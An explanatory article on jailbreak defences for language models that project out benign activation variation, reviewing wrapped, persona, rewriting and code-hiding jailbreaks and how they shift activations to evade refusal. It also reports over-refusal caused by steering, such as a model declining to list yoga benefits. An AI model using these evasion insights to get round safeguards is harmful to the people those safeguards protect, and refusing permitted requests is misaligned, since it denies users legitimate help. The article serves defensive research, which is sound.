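# Projecting out benign variation to expose harmful intent in language model activations

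## The problem: harmful requests that look benign inside the model

Projecting out benign variation is a way to defend large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, against people who try to trick them into giving harmful help. It works on the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt, not on the prompt's text. A defender collects ordinary harmless prompts and estimates the main ways in which their internal numbers differ from one another. The defender then removes that variation from the numbers for any new prompt and acts on what remains. Almost nothing should remain if the prompt is harmless, but something should remain if it is harmful, even when the attacker has disguised it as a story or a coding exercise.

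Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this training. Refusal training has improved, but sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. Much of the research on why jailbreaks succeed is based on studying the model's internals, and the projection defences grew out of this research.

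### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is usually several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding one contribution that draws on the earlier tokens and another computed from the vector itself. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Researchers usually read the activation at the prompt's last token because it can reflect everything before it. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the activations of prompts that the model handles alike tend to lie near each other.

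Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each group covers many topics, so the topics largely average out and the difference between harmful and harmless instructions remains. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could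 be dangerous.

The projection defences use a slight variant of this refusal direction. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean last-token activation of prompts that the model refused and subtracts the mean of those that it answered. It therefore sorts prompts by the model's response, whereas Arditi and colleagues sorted them by content. The two groupings mostly agree, but they differ on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

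There is also more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal. In the experiments in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. Refusals in general contexts were harder to control, and even five directions together did not control them reliably. Safety refusals are the ones that matter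 for defence against jailbreaks, so a single vector is a reasonable tool for that purpose.

### Why adding the vector to every prompt fails

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour at run time by adding a vector to its activations. To induce refusal, a defender multiplies the refusal direction by a number called the steering strength and adds the result at chosen layers while the model processes the prompt. This requires no retraining because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

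This is almost completely effective against jailbreaks if the defender applies it to every prompt. Sheng and colleagues tested that version as a control on three open models and seven kinds of jailbreak. The average share of attack prompts refused rose from 48% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, from about 21% to 100% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 25% to 99% on Gemma-2-9B.

In the same control, steering also made the models answer fewer safe questions. The XSTest benchmark includes safe questions that sound alarming, along the lines of how to kill the lights in a room. With steering, the share of these questions that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%, and Gemma's fell from 82.0% to 6.0%. Qwen's fell only from 97.2% to 71.6%, but its accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, so answering most of the safe questions did not mean that its other abilities were intact.

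Steering every prompt causes a lot of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because it moves every activation the same distance in the same direction. A vector long enough to move a jailbreak into the region where the model refuses will move most harmless prompts there too. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as they increased the steering strength. At the strength they report for Gemma-2-9B, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones, depending on the direction. Without steering, it refused 50% of each, because the test set was designed that way. *PatchBench* (2026) measures collateral damage from interventions on activations. In its experiments, the steering strength was chosen as a compromise between refusing harmful prompts and keeping answers good, but steering every prompt still noticeably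 degraded performance on benign ones.

A prompt's position along the refusal direction also evidently depends on more than how harmful it is. In *EmoRSS* (2026), emotional wording moved harmless requests along this direction toward refusal and made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refuse them more often, while harmful requests showed no consistent shift of this kind.

An obvious fix is to steer only the prompts that look harmful. Sheng and colleagues call methods that do this conditional steering. The defender compares the prompt's activation with the typical activation of harmful prompts and adds the vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. This can work as long as harmful prompts look harmful inside the model, but some jailbreak prompts don't.

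### How a wrapper moves a prompt

An attacker can keep the goal of a harmful request and change its framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. In the reframed version, the user asks for a movie script about a character who sets out to get a perfect score. The script has to describe, step by step, how the character breaks into the exam system, so it contains the guide. A harmful request placed in a benign-seeming context like this is a wrapped jailbreak.

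Most of the words in the wrapped prompt now concern scripts, characters and scenes, as they would in many innocent requests, and the last-token activation reflects the whole prompt. *InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a defence built around this problem, describes the effect as a shift of harmful prompts toward benign ones along the steering vector. A defence that checks a prompt's position along that vector will then measure an ordinary value and let the prompt through.

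Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence of such a shift in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions into harmless ones while keeping most of the words, and took the mean difference in activations across the pairs as a harmfulness vector. They then measured how closely activations at the end of the instruction aligned with this vector, with and without a jailbreak around the question. In most of their four models, successful jailbreaks markedly reduced this alignment. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B. The two jailbreaks that tended to reduce it most both surrounded the question with innocuous requests. One puts the question among requests for an inspirational platitude, an essay on flowers and a cookie recipe, and the other puts it in a list of poems to write.

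These wrappers were not the most successful attacks, though. The poems worked on only 33% of harmful questions in Vicuna 13B, while a role-play jailbreak worked on 97%. In Qwen 14B, another role-play attack also succeeded 97% of the time, with a smaller drop in harmfulness. So a lower harmfulness component often accompanies a successful jailbreak, but the size of the drop predicts the success rate poorly. Ball and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that the last-token activation's similarity to the refusal direction also falls sharply on jailbreak prompts.

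The shift is harder to interpret because harmfulness and refusal are separable inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the full input, after the formatting markers that a chat system appends. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. A jailbreak may therefore resemble a harmless prompt at the input's last token simply because the model is about to answer both.

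This caution also applies to the 2024 result, because Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vector from activations at a closing marker, which may also reflect refusal. They noticed this problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. The pattern held but was weaker in most models.

Jailbreaks also differ in which of the two components they lower. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, placed three attacks on a plane with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other, using a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

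| Attack | What the attacker does | Harmfulness component | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | gives the model a persona | stays high | falls |
| PAIR | rewrites the request in other words | falls | stays high |
| CodeAttack | hides the request in code | falls | falls |

CodeAttack prompts ended up close to benign ones on both axes. A defender could still detect the harm in a persona attack from the harmfulness direction, but could learn little from either axis about a CodeAttack prompt while the model reads it. Any trace of the intent at that stage would have to lie in other directions.

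*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a less tidy pattern when it analysed 32,507 prompts on one model, Vicuna-7B. Earlier studies had often used around a hundred. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from benign activations, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, the two groups overlapped, and half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts. Jailbreaks did move out of the harmful region, but often into areas of their own. The paper concludes that benign and harmful activations are not linearly separable in most layers, but it bases this on maps that reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, and groups that overlap on such a map can still be separable in the full space. The result is still evidence against any account in which a jailbreak simply moves a prompt from the harmful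 side of one line to the benign side.

### Removing what benign prompts vary in

The refusal direction is one of thousands, so an attacker who gives a prompt a benign value along it has not necessarily made the activation benign in every other respect. The proposal is to find the directions in which harmless prompts ordinarily differ from one another, remove them, and look for harmful intent in what remains.

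Three terms from geometry make this precise. If activations had only three numbers, the points for harmless prompts might lie scattered across a tabletop, with hardly any above or below it. The tabletop is a subspace, a flat slice of the larger space that can have any number of dimensions up to the full one. The vertical direction is orthogonal to the tabletop, at right angles to every line on it. Projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a point's position that lies in that subspace and drops the rest. Projecting onto the tabletop therefore keeps a point's place on the table and drops its height, while projecting onto the vertical keeps only the height.

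Some directions in the model's activations record ordinary differences between prompts, such as whether they ask for a poem, a recipe or a piece of code. Along these directions, a harmful exam request wrapped in a film script may look the same as an innocent film script. Projecting out these directions can expose the harmful request only if it also differs from innocent scripts in some other direction. If the difference lies entirely within the directions being removed, the projection removes the evidence of intent along with the wrapping.

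In real activation space, the tabletop corresponds to the benign subspace, which a defender estimates from a sample of harmless prompts. The vertical corresponds to what Wang and colleagues call the benign-invariant subspace, meaning the directions in which benign prompts barely vary. Projecting onto this subspace discards the benign subspace, so it is the same operation as projecting out benign variation. The name can wrongly suggest that the projection keeps whatever is benign.

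Sheng and colleagues use a term from linear algebra, the null space of the benign activations, for the directions in which the sampled benign prompts have no component. With real activations the component is very small rather than zero, so the null space is approximate. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "invariant" to describe the benign activations themselves, which steering leaves unchanged because it acts only at right angles to them.

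That last usage shows that the projection can serve two aims. The first is to detect harmful intent. Wang and colleagues remove the benign variation, check whether the remainder looks harmful, and steer the model to refuse if it does. The second is to leave benign prompts untouched. Sheng and colleagues compute the steering vector from the projected activation, so a prompt with almost no remainder is barely steered. Their method needs no separate decision about whether a prompt is harmful.

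A projection can prevent over-refusal and still fail to stop attacks, or the reverse. If it removed harmful intent along with the benign wrapping, it would leave benign prompts alone but stop no attacks. A projection that made every jailbreak stand out could still cause over-refusal if the defender's sample of harmless prompts had missed some kind of innocent request, such as one in a rare language or about an unusual task, whose activations also stand out.

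## The projection step by step and what it assumes

To apply the tabletop picture to a real model, a defender has to find the tabletop among thousands of dimensions and decide how much scatter above it to ignore. The defender can find the tabletop in advance with standard linear algebra. Deciding how much scatter to ignore takes judgement, and much of the method's success depends on that choice.

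### From harmless prompts to a projection matrix

Each activation is a list of d numbers, where d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The defender runs N harmless prompts through the model, records the last-token activation of each at one layer, and makes these lists the columns of a d × N matrix H. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 prompts, most of them general instructions. A defence that acts at several layers needs a separate H for each layer.

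The defender is looking for the null space, where none of these prompts has a component. If x is a vector of length 1, the component of an activation h along x is the product xᵀh: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The null space of H therefore contains every x for which xᵀH = 0. (Strictly it is the left null space, because x multiplies H from the left.)

H grows by a column with every prompt, so it is easier to work with HHᵀ, which has d rows and d columns however many prompts there are. The defender can build up HHᵀ one prompt at a time without storing H. The two matrices have the same left null space. If xᵀH = 0, then xᵀHHᵀ = 0 too. Conversely, if xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then xᵀHHᵀx = 0. This is the sum of the squares of the prompts' components along x, which is zero only if every component is zero, so xᵀH = 0.

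This sum of squares also gives a way to rank directions. HHᵀ has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue is uᵀHHᵀu, the sum of the sampled prompts' squared components along u. The sampled harmless prompts therefore have large components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and none along those with an eigenvalue of zero.

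The defender sorts the eigenvalues, treats the r smallest as zero, and makes their eigenvectors the columns of a matrix U. The projection matrix is P = UUᵀ. When P multiplies an activation h, Uᵀ measures the component of h along each of the r directions, and U rebuilds a vector from those components alone. The result, Ph, is the remainder. Projecting it again changes nothing, which *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* writes as P² = P.

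If the r eigenvalues are exactly zero, so is PH. Otherwise the squared entries of PH add up to the sum of the r eigenvalues that the defender treated as zero. No other projection onto r dimensions gives a smaller total for the sampled prompts. A detector can measure what remains after projection directly, while a steering defence multiplies it by a second matrix, fitted by regression, to push the model toward refusal.

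### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose each activation consists of only three numbers. The first, the topic axis, represents what a prompt is about. The second, the framing axis, runs from blunt questions (negative) to fiction (positive). Harmless prompts barely differ along the third, the quiet axis. Directions in real models rarely have such clean meanings. Harmless prompts average 0 on every axis, with standard deviations of 10 for topic, 5 for framing and 0.5 for the quiet axis, and the three vary independently.

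Dividing HHᵀ by the number of prompts gives a matrix with the squares of these numbers, 100, 25 and 0.25, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the three axes. The smallest eigenvalue is a hundredth of the next, so the defender treats it as zero. P keeps the number on the axis with that eigenvalue and replaces the other two with 0.

Plain harmful prompts sit at (0, −4, 3). Their bluntness gives the −4, and the 3 is on the quiet axis. The harmless average is 0, so the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is also (0, −4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0, −0.8, 0.6). A detector that scores prompts by their component along this direction gives plain harmful prompts 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

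Now an attacker wraps the same request in a story, which moves it to (0, 4, 3). Its score is −3.2 + 1.8 = −1.4, below the harmless average of 0. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to catch this jailbreak would also flag about 64% of harmless prompts.

The mean-difference detector is mediocre even against blunt requests. Scores for harmless prompts have a standard deviation of about 4 along its direction, nearly all of it from framing. With the threshold at 2.5, halfway between the two averages, the detector would flag about 27% of harmless prompts.

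The wrapper moved the request 8 units along the framing axis, but the projection discards everything on that axis, so the plain prompt and the wrapped one both become (0, 0, 3). The standard deviation of harmless prompts on the quiet axis is 0.5, which puts both attacks six standard deviations from the harmless mean. A threshold of 1.5 catches both and flags about one harmless prompt in 740.

This is a favourable case, because the harmful component, which has length 3, lies exactly along the quiet axis. If it instead tilts toward the benign subspace, so that the angle between them is θ, only 3 sin θ survives the projection. At 30 degrees, 1.5 survives, which is three standard deviations and only just reaches the threshold. At 10 degrees, 0.52 survives, which is about one standard deviation, and roughly 15% of harmless prompts score higher than that. At zero degrees, nothing survives.

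The detector can also make the opposite error and flag harmless prompts of a kind missing from the sample. Suppose requests on some unusual topic have a value of 2 on the quiet axis. That is four standard deviations, so the detector flags them. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would stop it from flagging these requests and still catch the two attacks above, but it would then miss any harmful component less than about 56 degrees from the benign subspace.

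Adding the missing topic to the sample may not solve this. If that topic made up a tenth of the harmless prompts, the smallest eigenvalue would rise from 0.25 to 0.65, still far below 25. The defender would still choose the quiet axis, and the topic would still score 2 on it. The defender could recalibrate the threshold, or treat the quiet axis as benign variation, which would also discard the evidence of harm.

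### Where to put the cutoff

The example has an obvious gap between 25 and 0.25. If the defender treated 25 as zero too, P would keep both the framing axis and the quiet one. The remainders of the two attacks and of a typical harmless prompt would then all have length 5. A cutoff that is too strict discards directions in which harmful prompts might have stood out.

Real activations seldom offer such a clear gap or an exact zero. *EvoEdit* (2025), a paper on changing the facts that a model has stored, notes that singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice, so its method needs a threshold as well. (The singular values of H are the square roots of the eigenvalues of HHᵀ.)

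Small samples do produce eigenvalues of exactly zero, but these are misleading. A thousand prompts can span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues are zero whatever the model does. A new harmless prompt will probably have components in those zero-eigenvalue directions. When Sheng and colleagues cut their harmless sample from 14,000 prompts to 3,000, the average score on four utility benchmarks fell from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000 prompts, the defended model refused 99.7% of attacks, up from 91.9% with the full sample, probably because the method was steering harmful and harmless prompts alike.

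Researchers have used several rules for the cutoff:

- Sheng and colleagues treat a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues as zero, typically the smallest 60%. In Llama-3.1-8B this puts about 2,458 directions in the approximate null space and leaves about 1,638 in the benign subspace.
- AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing stored facts, treats singular values below a fixed number such as 0.02 as zero, according to *BetaEdit* (2026).
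- Adam-NSCL, a method for teaching a model new tasks without disturbing old ones, takes the directions whose singular value is at most some multiple of the smallest, according to *LibContinual* (2025).

The effect of a fixed eigenvalue cutoff changes with sample size unless the defender divides HHᵀ by N, because HHᵀ is a sum over prompts and doubling the sample roughly doubles every eigenvalue. A cutoff set at a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue depends on the least reliable eigenvalue. Using a fixed fraction of directions avoids both problems, but it classes 60% of directions as empty whether or not harmless prompts use them.

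The only way to know whether a cutoff works is to test it. Sheng and colleagues varied the fraction on Llama-3.1-8B, whose average utility score without the defence is 67.1:

| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Attack prompts refused (%) | Average utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 92 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 98 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 42.1 |

Enlarging the null space to as much as 60% of the directions caused no measurable loss. At 99%, only about 41 directions remained in the benign subspace, apparently too few to hold the variation among harmless prompts, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 81% to 33%. The wide useful range is reassuring, since theory doesn't determine the right fraction. But choosing it still required harmful examples, because Sheng and colleagues selected both the fraction and the layers to steer by how well the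 lengths of the steering vectors separated harmless prompts from malicious ones.

### Whether to subtract the average

The defender can centre the data before computing HHᵀ by subtracting the average harmless activation from every column of H. Sheng and colleagues do not do this, and neither does *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*.

With centred data, an eigenvalue divided by N is the variance of harmless prompts along its eigenvector; with uncentred data, it is the variance plus the square of the mean. A direction along which every harmless prompt has the same large value therefore counts as unused if the data are centred and as heavily used if they are not.

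Uncentred data suits steering because the steering rule multiplies P by the raw activation, and the result should be near zero for harmless prompts. A defender who centres the data has to subtract the same average from each new activation, so that the remainder is P(h − average). Otherwise, the remainder of every harmless prompt contains the same constant vector.

Leaving the average in can also hide harmful intent. Suppose harmless prompts in the example averaged 20 on the quiet axis instead of 0, with the same small spread, and harmful prompts had 23. The uncentred value for this axis would be 400.25, the largest of the three, so the defender would discard the axis that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With centred data, its variance would still be 0.25 and harmful prompts would still stand out by 3. The average takes up roughly one direction among thousands, so this matters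 only if harmful intent happens to lie along it.

### Four assumptions

**Harmless prompts vary mainly along a few directions.** If they varied equally in all of them, the defender could not remove the variation without removing everything. The rank, linear algebra's usual count of directions, doesn't help here because even slight noise in a new direction raises it by one. Researchers instead use measures called effective rank, which give weak directions less weight. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the example this is 125.25 / 100, or about 1.25, although the ordinary rank is 3. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure based on the entropy of the singular values,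 which runs from 1, when one direction carries all the variation, to the full dimension, when all directions carry equal amounts. It gives about 2.1 for the example, so the same data can look nearly one-dimensional or about two-dimensional, depending on the measure.

The evidence from real models is also mixed. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) collected last-token activations for thousands of scientific abstracts in 11 models. Within one subject, such as physics, fewer than 10% of the directions often accounted for at least 90% of the variance. A defender's sample mixes many subjects and kinds of task, so its variation will probably spread over more directions.

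Wang, Ge and colleagues studied 10 million activations from ordinary text, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention outputs, which a layer draws from earlier tokens, had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension. The projection defences instead use the residual stream, the running vector to which layers add these outputs, and its effective rank was about 90%.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. If a tenth of the directions shared 90% of the variance evenly and the other directions shared the rest evenly, the entropy measure would still be 60% of the full dimension. But a value of 90% implies a more even spread than this, so the running vector in ordinary text is not strongly low-rank. Saglam and colleagues' setting is closer to that of the defences, because Saglam and colleagues and the defences both read the last token of a complete input.

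**Harmful intent has a component outside the benign subspace.** *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* presents this as a property of malicious prompts, but the algebra doesn't imply it, because P depends only on harmless prompts. Only measurements on real models can show how large the outside component is. Work by Saglam and colleagues gives some reason to expect one. They inspected prompts that scored high on low-variance directions and found the vocabulary of subfields, such as condensed matter as opposed to particle physics. Low-variance directions can therefore carry specific meaning, but this means that specific harmless meanings will also end up in the remainder.

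The projection assumes that the sample covers the harmless prompts that users will send later. Sheng and colleagues test this by measuring the share of a new harmless activation's squared length that lies inside the benign subspace. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, their 14,000 prompts gave shares of 0.959 to 0.993. When they removed all the maths problems from the sample, the share for maths prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92, while accuracy on two maths benchmarks stayed within about four percentage points for all three models they tested. So a sample can cover a kind of task that it doesn't contain, at least when related prompts use many of the same directions.

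Harmless prompts that sound harmful are a harder test for detectors. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that tracks a model's uncertainty from layer to layer, without projection. It separated harmful prompts from routine assistant requests better than from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a collection of test prompts for jailbreak research. Many of these harmless prompts touch on sensitive themes, and one requests an email asking a user for login credentials. A projection estimated from routine requests would probably have the same difficulty.

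A defender can add such borderline prompts to the sample, but this can make jailbreaks harder to detect. Saglam and colleagues found that the final-layer activations of jailbreaks overlap with those of harmless prompts written in a similarly tricky style. The more of these harmless prompts the sample contains, the more the benign subspace extends into the region where jailbreaks lie.

**The projection assumes that the effects of a wrapper and the request inside it add up.** In the example, the story adds (0, 8, 0) to the activation and leaves the 3 on the quiet axis unchanged. In another model, the story might weaken the request's harmful component, so that the wrapped prompt lands at (0, 4, 0.5) and can't be distinguished from harmless prompts after projection.

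Some evidence suggests that meanings do add. Saglam and colleagues subtracted the average activation of a set of questions from the average activation of the same questions with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Adding the resulting vector at the last token made models reason step by step without being asked, more clearly in Mistral-24B than in Llama-3.1-8B. They call the result preliminary, and it concerns an instruction with a known effect on the answer, so it doesn't show that a story and a bomb recipe add in the same way.

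### Why nearly zero is not zero

If Ph is exactly zero, steering with a projection adds a zero vector to h, so the activation doesn't change. The later layers then compute what they would have computed without the defence, and the model gives the next word the same probabilities.

The guarantee extends to several layers if the remainder is exactly zero at each one. When the defence leaves one layer unchanged, the next layer's activation is the same as in the undefended model, which is the activation that went into the defender's sample. If the defence also steers generated tokens, their remainders must be zero too, although the sample came from the ends of prompts.

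With real activations, the remainder is small but not zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. If 0.7% to 4.1% of a harmless activation's squared length lies outside the benign subspace, as in the coverage figures from Sheng and colleagues, the remainder has roughly 8% to 20% of the activation's length. With uncentred data, the shared average also counts toward the covered part, so the remainder may be even larger relative to the differences between prompts.

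Whether a remainder of this size matters depends on how much the defence scales it. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example the defence needs a push of length 30 to make the model refuse. It then has to multiply the remainder of 3 by 10. A harmless prompt with 0.5 on the quiet axis gets a push of 5, and one from the unsampled topic gets a push of 20. Changing the steering strength scales all of these pushes equally, so it can't improve the ratio between them.

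The model may also react strongly to small changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues removed everything from the running vector, then restored its directions one by one in order of importance while measuring how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted text. They had to restore 96.9% of the directions to recover 99% of the lost performance. So directions with little variance do affect the output, and a push along them may matter even though ordinary prompts seldom go there. Even a slight change in probabilities can alter one word of an answer, which then affects the words that follow.

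*BetaEdit* shows the effect of an approximate null space in model editing, where the null space is used to protect facts the model already has. In its experiments on Llama-3-8B, each AlphaEdit edit slightly disturbed this knowledge. The disturbance grew as edits accumulated, and often exceeded that of a method with no null-space constraint. *BetaEdit* traces the problem to singular values that are small but not zero. Steering doesn't change the weights, so errors can't build up from one user's prompt to the next. They can still build up from layer to layer within a single answer, because a slightly shifted activation at one layer changes the input to the next.

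### Comparison with the Fisher discriminant

The Fisher discriminant is a much older way to separate two groups whose members vary a lot in irrelevant ways. It finds the direction along which the group means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. That direction is the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the means. When the axes vary independently, this divides each entry of the difference by the variance along that axis.

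In the example, the mean difference is (0, −4, 3) and the variances are 100, 25 and 0.25. The weights are therefore 0 for topic, −0.16 for framing and 12 for the quiet axis. The plain harmful prompt scores 0.64 + 36, or about 36.6, and the wrapped jailbreak scores −0.64 + 36, or about 35.4. Fisher's method thus catches the wrapped jailbreak without discarding any direction. The table compares the three detectors, with every score in standard deviations of harmless prompts:

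| Prompt | Activation | Mean difference | Projection | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (0, −4, 3) | 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Wrapped jailbreak | (0, 4, 3) | −0.3 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Harmless, unsampled topic | (0, 0, 2) | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The projection behaves like a coarse version of Fisher's method. It gives noisy directions a weight of zero and the rest equal weights, whereas Fisher's method adjusts each weight to the noise in that direction. Both wrongly flag the unsampled topic because they give the most weight to directions in which the sampled prompts vary least.

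Fisher's method does better when the harm lies mostly inside the benign subspace. If a harmful prompt differs from harmless ones only by a component of length 3 at 10 degrees to that subspace, Fisher's method separates them by about 1.2 standard deviations and the projection by about 1.0. At zero degrees, the separations are 0.6 and 0. The projection does better against extreme wrappers. A story that pushed the request to 50 on the framing axis would lower its Fisher score to about 4.6 standard deviations, while its projected score would stay at 6.

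The larger differences between the projection and Fisher's method are practical. Fisher's method divides by the variances, and in thousands of dimensions the smallest variances are hard to estimate. Underestimating one by a factor of ten makes the weight of that direction ten times too large. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the defender has to add a small constant to every variance before inverting it. The projection uses the same unreliable directions but never divides by their variances. It also needs no harmful examples, at least in its simplest form, where the detector measures only the length of the remainder, whereas Fisher's method needs them to compute the mean difference.

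### What a projection can add

Projecting an activation cannot add information about whether a prompt is harmful. The remainder Ph can be computed from the full activation h, so any detector that works on Ph can also be applied to h by projecting first. The best possible detector for h is therefore at least as good as the best one for Ph, which is an instance of the data-processing inequality in information theory. A projection can expose harmful intent only by making existing evidence easier to use.

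The projection can still help a lot, because no defender has the best possible detector. For one thing, the defender needs fewer labelled examples. A linear classifier for Llama-3.1-8B has a weight for each of 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Saglam and colleagues excluded subjects with under 4,000 abstracts from their study for this reason. Harmless prompts are easy to collect and harmful ones are scarcer, so it helps to rule out directions using the harmless prompts before using any harmful ones.

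The projection leaves one dimension out of three in the example, but the reduction is modest at the cutoff that Sheng and colleagues use. About 2,458 dimensions remain, more than the 2,000 malicious prompts they had for the next step, so they still needed a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting.

The projection also resists shifts along benign directions. A classifier trained on blunt harmful requests would give some weight to bluntness, because bluntness distinguished them from the harmless prompts, and an attacker can exploit that by wrapping a request in a story. After projection, a prompt at (0, y, 3) has the same remainder for every value of y, so moving it along the story axis doesn't help the attacker. The protection covers only the directions that the defender removed, and an attacker who finds a wrapper that lowers the quiet component can still get through.

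Finally, the defender can keep using an existing detector. The mean-difference direction (0, −0.8, 0.6) failed on the wrapped jailbreak when it scored the full activation. Applied to the remainder, it gives both attacks 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3. Both attacks are again six standard deviations out, without any retraining. The threshold also stays valid if users start to send more fiction or code, as long as these prompts differ from the old ones only in the directions that the projection removes.

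## Earlier uses: network traffic, novelty detection and model editing

Engineers projected out normal variation long before anyone tried it on language models. Chemical engineers used it to find faults in industrial processes, where many sensor readings rise and fall together, and network researchers adapted their method to detect unusual traffic. A second line of work, in machine learning, uses the same projection to change a model's weights while preserving what the model already does. The defences for language models draw on both lines of work.

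### A monitor for network traffic

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) is about detecting sudden jumps or drops in the traffic between two points of a large network. One cause of a jump is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. Measuring the flow between every pair of points takes a lot of resources, but operators already record how much traffic each link carries. However, each link carries many flows at once, so a spike in one flow can be barely visible on any link it crosses. Ordinary variation hides the spike, much as it hides the harmful request in a wrapped jailbreak.

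Their data covered two networks, with 49 and 41 links. They had one traffic measurement per link for every ten minutes of a week, which made 1,008 vectors for each network. They subtracted each link's average and computed the principal components, which are the eigenvectors described above, ordered from the largest eigenvalue down. The first three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance, because traffic on all the links follows the same daily pattern.

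To choose a cutoff, they went through the components in order and stopped at the first one along which the week's data strayed more than three standard deviations from the mean. The four components before it formed the normal subspace, which corresponds to the benign subspace. The monitor needs no examples of attacks. It projects each new measurement onto the remaining directions and raises an alarm if the squared length of the projection passes a threshold. A statistical formula sets the threshold from the eigenvalues of those directions and a chosen false alarm rate, here 0.1%, or about one false alarm a week.

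To get reference labels, Lakhina and colleagues fitted smooth curves to each flow's history, which the monitor never used, and marked large departures from the curves as anomalies. Judged against the labels from one of their two fitting methods, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 largest anomalies in three weeks of data. It raised 11 false alarms in 2,998 normal intervals, ten of them on Abilene, a US research network with noisier measurements. They also added artificial spikes to every flow. The monitor detected 90% to 93% of the large spikes and 5% to 15% of the smaller ones, which they wanted it to ignore.

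The paper also shows which anomalies the monitor can miss. If an anomaly of size f makes an angle θ with the normal subspace, only f sin θ of it survives the projection, as in the three-dimensional example above. Normal traffic can leave a remainder of length up to the alarm threshold, δ, which might cancel part of the anomaly, so detection is certain only if f sin θ is greater than 2δ. To guarantee an alarm, an anomaly at 30 degrees must be twice as large as one at a right angle, and an anomaly at 10 degrees nearly six times as large. The normal subspace aligns more closely with the flows that vary most, and the monitor did detect spikes of a fixed size less often in the larger flows, though Lakhina and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an anomaly would lie entirely in that subspace.

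After an alarm, the monitor also uses the direction of the remainder to identify the flow responsible. Each flow crosses a known set of links, so a spike in it pushes the measurements in a known direction. The monitor tries every flow and picks the one that best explains the remainder. Judged against the same reference labels, it identified the correct flow for 18 of the 21 anomalies it had detected.

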